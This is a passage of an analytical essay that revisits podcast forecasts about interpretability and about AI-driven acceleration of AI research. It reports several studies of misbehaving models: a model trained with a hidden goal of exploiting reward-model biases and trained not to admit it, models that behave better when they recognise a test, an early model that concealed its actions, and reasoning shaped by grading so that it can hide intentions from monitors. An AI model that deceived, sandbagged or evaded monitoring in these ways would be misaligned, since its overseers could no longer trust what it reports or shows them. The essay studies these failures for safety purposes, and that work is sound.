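Patel answered that somebody still has to label the features, and that those labels could be wrong in the same way. Bricken conceded part of this. He said the autoencoder would ideally learn from all kinds of text, but if that required too many resources, he would narrow the text down to roughly the examples he'd use for a probe. He would still get many directions to compare instead of one. That helps with discovery, but not much with the final step of the GPT-7 test, where someone has to decide that a certain circuit represents deception rather than, say, tact. That decision requires trustworthy examples of deception, as a probe does.

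Because there were so many features, Bricken expected models to label them. He knew of a feature that a person had labelled as Latin words, which a model had narrowed down to Latin words that define plants. A model could also edit a text, predict whether a feature would respond, and check the prediction. Alternatively, two models could debate what the feature does. The team had already found a feature that took specialist knowledge to understand. Three features responded to Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and the third made no sense until a colleague realised that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text.

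By May 2025 the test had become less specific. Patel asked what would lead Bricken to approve "Claude 8", and he said that ideally researchers could "almost verify or prove" how the model would behave. If they couldn't do that in time, they would use whatever tools they had, such as a list of the features active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Patel compared the ideal to explaining the outcome of the Second World War with particle physics, and asked again about probes. This time Bricken wanted to use them alongside two other methods, talking to the model and his own work. He compared talking to the model to therapy, a probe to a polygraph and his own work to neurosurgery.

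Although the ideal had grown more ambitious, the practical plan had become more modest. The change in the plan seems more informative because it concerned what he expected to have when the time came.

### Looking for a planted flaw

In 2024 Bricken called it an open question whether his methods could find a hidden behaviour in a model before anyone had seen it happen. Anthropic tested something close to this in an auditing game published in March 2025. One team gave a model a flaw, and other teams had three days to find it without being told what it was.

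The flaw was a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which companies often use to score a language model's answers during training. The organisers trained their model on invented documents about 52 of these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them and not to admit it. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and discouraged people from seeing a doctor. To win, a team had to find the goal behind these odd habits as well as the habits themselves. The organisers left a few of the biases out of the later training, but the model exploited them anyway, so it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

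The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Bricken told Patel that one interpretability team needed just 90 minutes. The result shows that access matters a great deal, but it is a less clean test of sparse autoencoders, because a team that can search the training data may find the invented documents there. The teams also knew there was something to find.

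Bricken then said he had built an agent, a version of Claude with the team's tools, that was "also able to win the auditing game" from start to finish. It noticed a feature for chocolate, asked the model what to put in tomato soup, and then tested its explanation by making up new research findings about AI models.

Anthropic's July 2025 paper on auditing agents reports how often this worked. Under conditions like those of the human teams, a single agent found the root cause 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations. Bricken's claim was therefore true in the sense that the agent could win, but a listener would probably have imagined a much higher success rate. At 13%, ten independent attempts would include at least one success 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which answer was right.

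A 42% success rate is also too low for a release test. If an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a flaw like this one, and the pooled agents never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance only to about 6%. Still, the forecast that models would take over much of the labelling and testing has held up better than the six-month forecast. By 2026, agents were also doing some kinds of alignment research.

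### Google DeepMind changes course

In the same month as the auditing game, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results that bear on Bricken's argument with Patel. The team compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways that the training examples didn't cover. Linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and new kinds of request. Single features from a sparse autoencoder did poorly. Combinations of about twenty features worked adequately on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

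That counts against the 2024 position, because Bricken had expected probes to be the method that would pick out the wrong direction. Part of his case survives, since harmful requests are easy to label, but nobody has a large set of examples in which a capable model is known to be deceiving people. A few months later, a group led by Kenny Peng replied more generally that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unknown concepts but poor for acting on known ones. The auditing game fits this argument well, since the teams had no labels for a flaw they hadn't found yet.

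In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main aim. It now prefers to start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim. He thought an explanation of the actual mechanism is more likely to hold for future models, and that work on circuits was still making good progress. Neither side has a result that settles this. But a company deciding on a release next month can only use methods that work now, which favours Nanda's approach for the purpose Bricken and Patel were discussing.

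### Interpretability in release decisions

Anthropic has used these tools before releasing models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in September 2025, described features that became active when the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these features, bad behaviour became somewhat more common, which suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it still described its use of interpretability as an experiment.

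The closest result to Bricken's deception circuit appeared in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In some episodes, an early version of the model hid what it was doing, and features linked to concealment and manipulation were active at the time, even when its written reasoning left its intentions unclear. This is roughly what Bricken had hoped to see, except that the researchers examined these episodes because they had already noticed the behaviour. For the GPT-7 test, such features would have to give a warning before anyone noticed the deception, and the absence of a warning would have to mean that the model is honest.

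The formal case for safety draws on much more than features. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One is that hidden misalignment that is both severe and present across most situations is "very unlikely". This claim is based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of the finished models. Anthropic judges that each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the four being fairly independent of one another. If the models can tell when they are being tested, for example, both the assessment and the experience with earlier models become weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, and Bricken called it "the really scary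 one" in 2025.

This argument is much closer to his fallback than to a near-proof. The risk rating has also worsened. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

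Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

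The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR (2026) also received other material for its March review of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

As models improve, people can no longer consider them safe just because their capabilities are limited. Bricken's test was meant for a model that could do serious harm but that people could trust because they had examined how it works inside. In METR's assessment, nobody could justify that kind of trust in the models of mid-2026.

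### Unreadable reasoning

Understanding how models work inside would matter more if people could no longer read models' reasoning. Current reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and monitors can read that text. In May 2025 Patel asked whether models would switch to a dense language of their own, which the guests called Neuralese. Bricken thought it "somewhat likely", because each token costs money and a compressed language would use fewer. He expected the pressure to grow once agents talked mostly to one another. Douglas said models had so far shown a surprisingly strong bias towards ordinary text. He thought working with people would keep agents readable, but working with other agents would push them towards language that people can't read.

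Small signs of drift had already appeared in 2025. In tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 sometimes included strings of words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions", used with unclear meanings. But this looked more like a dialect than a compressed code, and much of it was repetitive, so it didn't obviously save tokens.

The search agents in *KARL* offer some evidence for Douglas's view, because an untrained model could use the trained model's summaries, which wouldn't have helped it if they had been written in a private code. The experiment was small, though, and the agents weren't under much pressure to be brief.

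Bricken gave no date, so his forecast remains open. The more immediate problem in 2026 is that readable reasoning may be misleading. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights a disclosure from Anthropic's August report that training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". If a grader can see the reasoning, training may reward thoughts that look good to the grader, and a model can learn to leave out the bad ones while acting on them. The model would still write plain English, so a monitor that looked only for strange language would not detect the omission.

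## Forecasts about AI doing AI research

In *How LLMs actually think*, Patel asked Douglas and Bricken whether a thousand copies of either of them, running as agents, would cause an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and each generation would build a better one, so progress would run far ahead of what human researchers could manage. Most models of this process came from economists, and Patel wanted to ask people who did the research.

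Both guests expected a large speed-up in engineering. Douglas thought it was very clear that models would do many of his daily software tasks within a couple of years. Bricken found it plausible that they would do most of his within a few years, if they gained a few more nines of reliability and longer, cheaper context. When Patel asked whether that would cause an intelligence explosion, Bricken said no, but that it would accelerate research. He thought the gains would compound, because faster engineering lets a team run more experiments.

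Douglas said computing power was an important limit. Most AI companies had more experiments than chips to run them on, so they had to wait, much as biologists wait for cells to grow. Patel added that people used to imagine an AI improving itself by rewriting its own code. A language model instead has to train a successor, and each generation takes perhaps 100 times as much compute as the last. Douglas agreed that this would slow progress.

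### The research cycle

Douglas described research as a cycle in which a researcher has an idea, tests it in training runs of increasing size, and works out what went wrong. The last step takes far more effort than outsiders expect. Many researchers keep long lists of ideas. The hard part is research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to test when there is little evidence.

The evidence is thin because an idea that helps a small model can hurt a large one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a standard model's loss (its average error in predicting text) is $4C^{-0.06}$, where $C$ is the compute relative to the smallest test run, and a modified design's loss is $3.8C^{-0.05}$. The modified design's loss is 5% lower in the smallest run and nearly 3% lower at ten times the compute. The advantage disappears at about 170 times the compute, and at 10,000 times the modified design's loss is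 4% higher. A researcher who has only the small runs must guess whether the shrinking gap is a real trend or noise.

Douglas said a company therefore has to spend some of its research compute on big runs as well as small experiments, because a team that only made small models more efficient might end up with methods that don't work at larger scale.

He also asked why, if engineering were the main limit, Google couldn't speed up Gemini by bringing in thousands more of its engineers. He answered that a shortage of compute and taste held the Gemini team back more than engineering did. Bricken, however, said his interpretability team had plenty of ideas and wanted more engineers to test them.

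### Ten times the compute

Patel asked how much more effective Douglas would be with ten times as many chips. Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would be maybe five times faster. Patel called this an "elasticity of 0.5", apparently dividing five by ten. If research speed follows a power law in compute, the elasticity is the exponent $a$ in

$$10^{a} = 5, \qquad a = \log_{10} 5 \approx 0.7$$

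An exponent of 0.5 would have made the programme only 3.2 times faster.

We can also use the guess to roughly answer the question about copies. Suppose research speed is $S = C^{a}L^{1-a}$, where $C$ is compute and $L$ is labour, both relative to today. If compute stays fixed, extra labour has the following effect.

| Increase in labour | Speed-up if $a = 0.7$ | Speed-up if $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
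| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 32 |

A hundredfold increase in labour would thus make research about four times faster. This figure is only illustrative, since it assumes that Douglas's guess was right, that doubling both inputs doubles the speed, that the exponents stay constant over a hundredfold change, and that an agent's labour is as good as a researcher's, including in taste. The constant exponents are especially doubtful, because a team with unlimited labour and no more chips would eventually run out of useful things to do. A thousand copies of Douglas also might not be a thousandfold increase in labour. If a programme already had a thousand researchers as good as him, the copies would double its labour and make research about 23% faster.

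### What the guests added in 2025

In the second episode with Patel, the guests had more reason to expect agents to be good at the research itself. Machine-learning research suits RL because a computer can measure loss, so a lower loss can serve as a verifiable reward. However, a company can afford thousands of small training runs but only a few large ones, so an agent rewarded for the results may learn to find ideas that help only small models.

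They also argued that speeding up a top researcher 100 times would matter even if the AI had no better ideas than the researcher. The gain depends on how much of the researcher's time is spent waiting for experiments. If it is half, making the other half 100 times faster only about doubles the overall pace, unless there are enough chips to run many more experiments in parallel.

Their forecast that checking agents' work would become the bottleneck has held up well. Code review was already the bottleneck at the firms that Chen and Stratton followed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck in AI development too if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews proposed changes, and Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

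### Code written and tasks completed

Agents' code output has grown much faster than anyone thinks research has. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude's share was above 90% in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's research became five times faster between those quarters.

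Part of the reason is that people use AI to write code for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but probably no one would have spent four years on them.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate research output from the eightfold figure. In all of his economic models, a researcher's total output more than doubles if each line of code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption would be false if the extra code were for low-value jobs.

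Surveys have a similar problem. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means the company would be equally happy to give up all its AI tools if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It considers this very unlikely. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times faster, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions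 poorly.

Completed tasks are a more relevant measure. On the most open-ended coding sessions at Anthropic, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. According to OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so neither company's figures cover all of a researcher's work.

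Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic's own models did the rating, and Claude still worked under human supervision. The rise is so large that the share probably did increase, but it doesn't show how much faster the research is going. Agents might lead a quarter of the projects because they took them over from people, or because the company added cheap projects that people would never have started.

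### METR's estimate of overall speed

METR made the most direct attempt to measure the overall effect. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They tracked scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

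METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR discloses this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

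Anthropic's own view was closer to METR's than the public knew. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. (Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low.)

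The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment, which she didn't work on, that Anthropic has already crossed it.

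The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) makes a good objection to the 80% in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of RL. Epoch AI dates the change in the best scores across the industry to April of that year. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit later, and coding agents had little to do with its acceleration. METR says that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and its estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. A late benefit from RL would explain both, but not why METR, after seeing the internal evidence, still thought AI was the main cause by October. The doubling seems fairly well supported, but how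 much of it to attribute to AI depends mostly on how far one trusts METR's reading of documents that nobody else can see.

### What OpenAI's loss data add

In November, OpenAI published the loss of its base models, before any RL. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

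In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed loss figures for 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the acceleration and 17% a year after it.

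The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low, so it doesn't mean that research became seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may result from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

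Loss also doesn't measure what RL adds. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, makes the same general point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports from a METR research note that the capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. The catch-up explanation seems at least as likely as a sudden contribution from automated researchers.

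### Research taste

Agents do very well once somebody has chosen the problem and how to score it. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

The same month, Anthropic gave agents a more open problem, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% after about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and scored 97% after 800 hours of combined work. But their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is the danger Douglas had described in 2024.

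*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) compared agents with a larger group of 28 experienced researchers. The agents worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat the researchers' ideas. Here too, people had already defined the faults and the measurements.

Judging which research is worth doing is harder for AI models. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a test in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least that high about 4% of the time, and the best of several models is more likely to have had a lucky score. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near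 chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it, which is consistent with the earlier score being luck.

Anthropic found more progress on smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because the test includes only moments when the researcher went wrong, 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement still suggests that agents may learn to correct course within a project well before they can choose the project.

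Anthropic argues that this may be enough, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Douglas had said much the same in 2024, when he agreed with Patel that many small improvements were more likely than a single breakthrough. But agents with poor taste can make up for it only by using more compute. If good taste raises the share of ideas that work from one in twenty to one in ten, a team that has it needs half as many experiments for each success.

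### Compute

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. That doesn't fit easily with Douglas's guess of 2024. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it made progress about 1.8 times faster, which would take about seven times the labour with a labour exponent of 0.3. Anthropic's staff claimed only a fourfold gain in March, which would make research 1.5 times faster. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, accepts the larger implied gain in research work, because limited compute and diminishing returns mean doubling progress takes far more than double the effort.

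The calculation leaves out that agents could also use compute more efficiently. If they make each experiment 28% more efficient, a fourfold gain in labour is enough to reach 1.8. That is a modest improvement for systems that can speed up a small training program 52 times, though large programs are already much better tuned. Compute probably still limits research, but labour and compute are less separate than they seemed in 2024, because much of agents' engineering work is getting more experiments out of the same chips.

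The guests' newer worry was inference compute, the computing power needed to run models after training. They expected it to run short in 2027 and 2028, so the forecast isn't due yet. The second episode also includes an estimate that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, could supply the equivalent of 100 people. The arithmetic works if, for example, the chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and a person thinks at ten tokens a second. But the estimate relies on a weak premise, that a model's token is worth as much as a person's. If an agent needs ten times as many tokens to reach the same result, the chip supplies the equivalent of only ten people. If only one attempt in ten also succeeds, it supplies the equivalent of one.

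Anthropic's weak-supervision project gives a rough check on the estimate of 100 people per H100. Its agents used about $18,000 of compute in 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, each of the 100 should cost three cents an hour, 750 times less. Some of the $18,000 presumably paid for experiments, and an agent may do more in an hour than a person, but the gap is large enough to make the estimate look very optimistic for research.

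By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was already using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. The chips that run this AI are also needed to serve customers, train new models and run experiments, so a shortage of inference would slow research even if the agents were good enough to do it.
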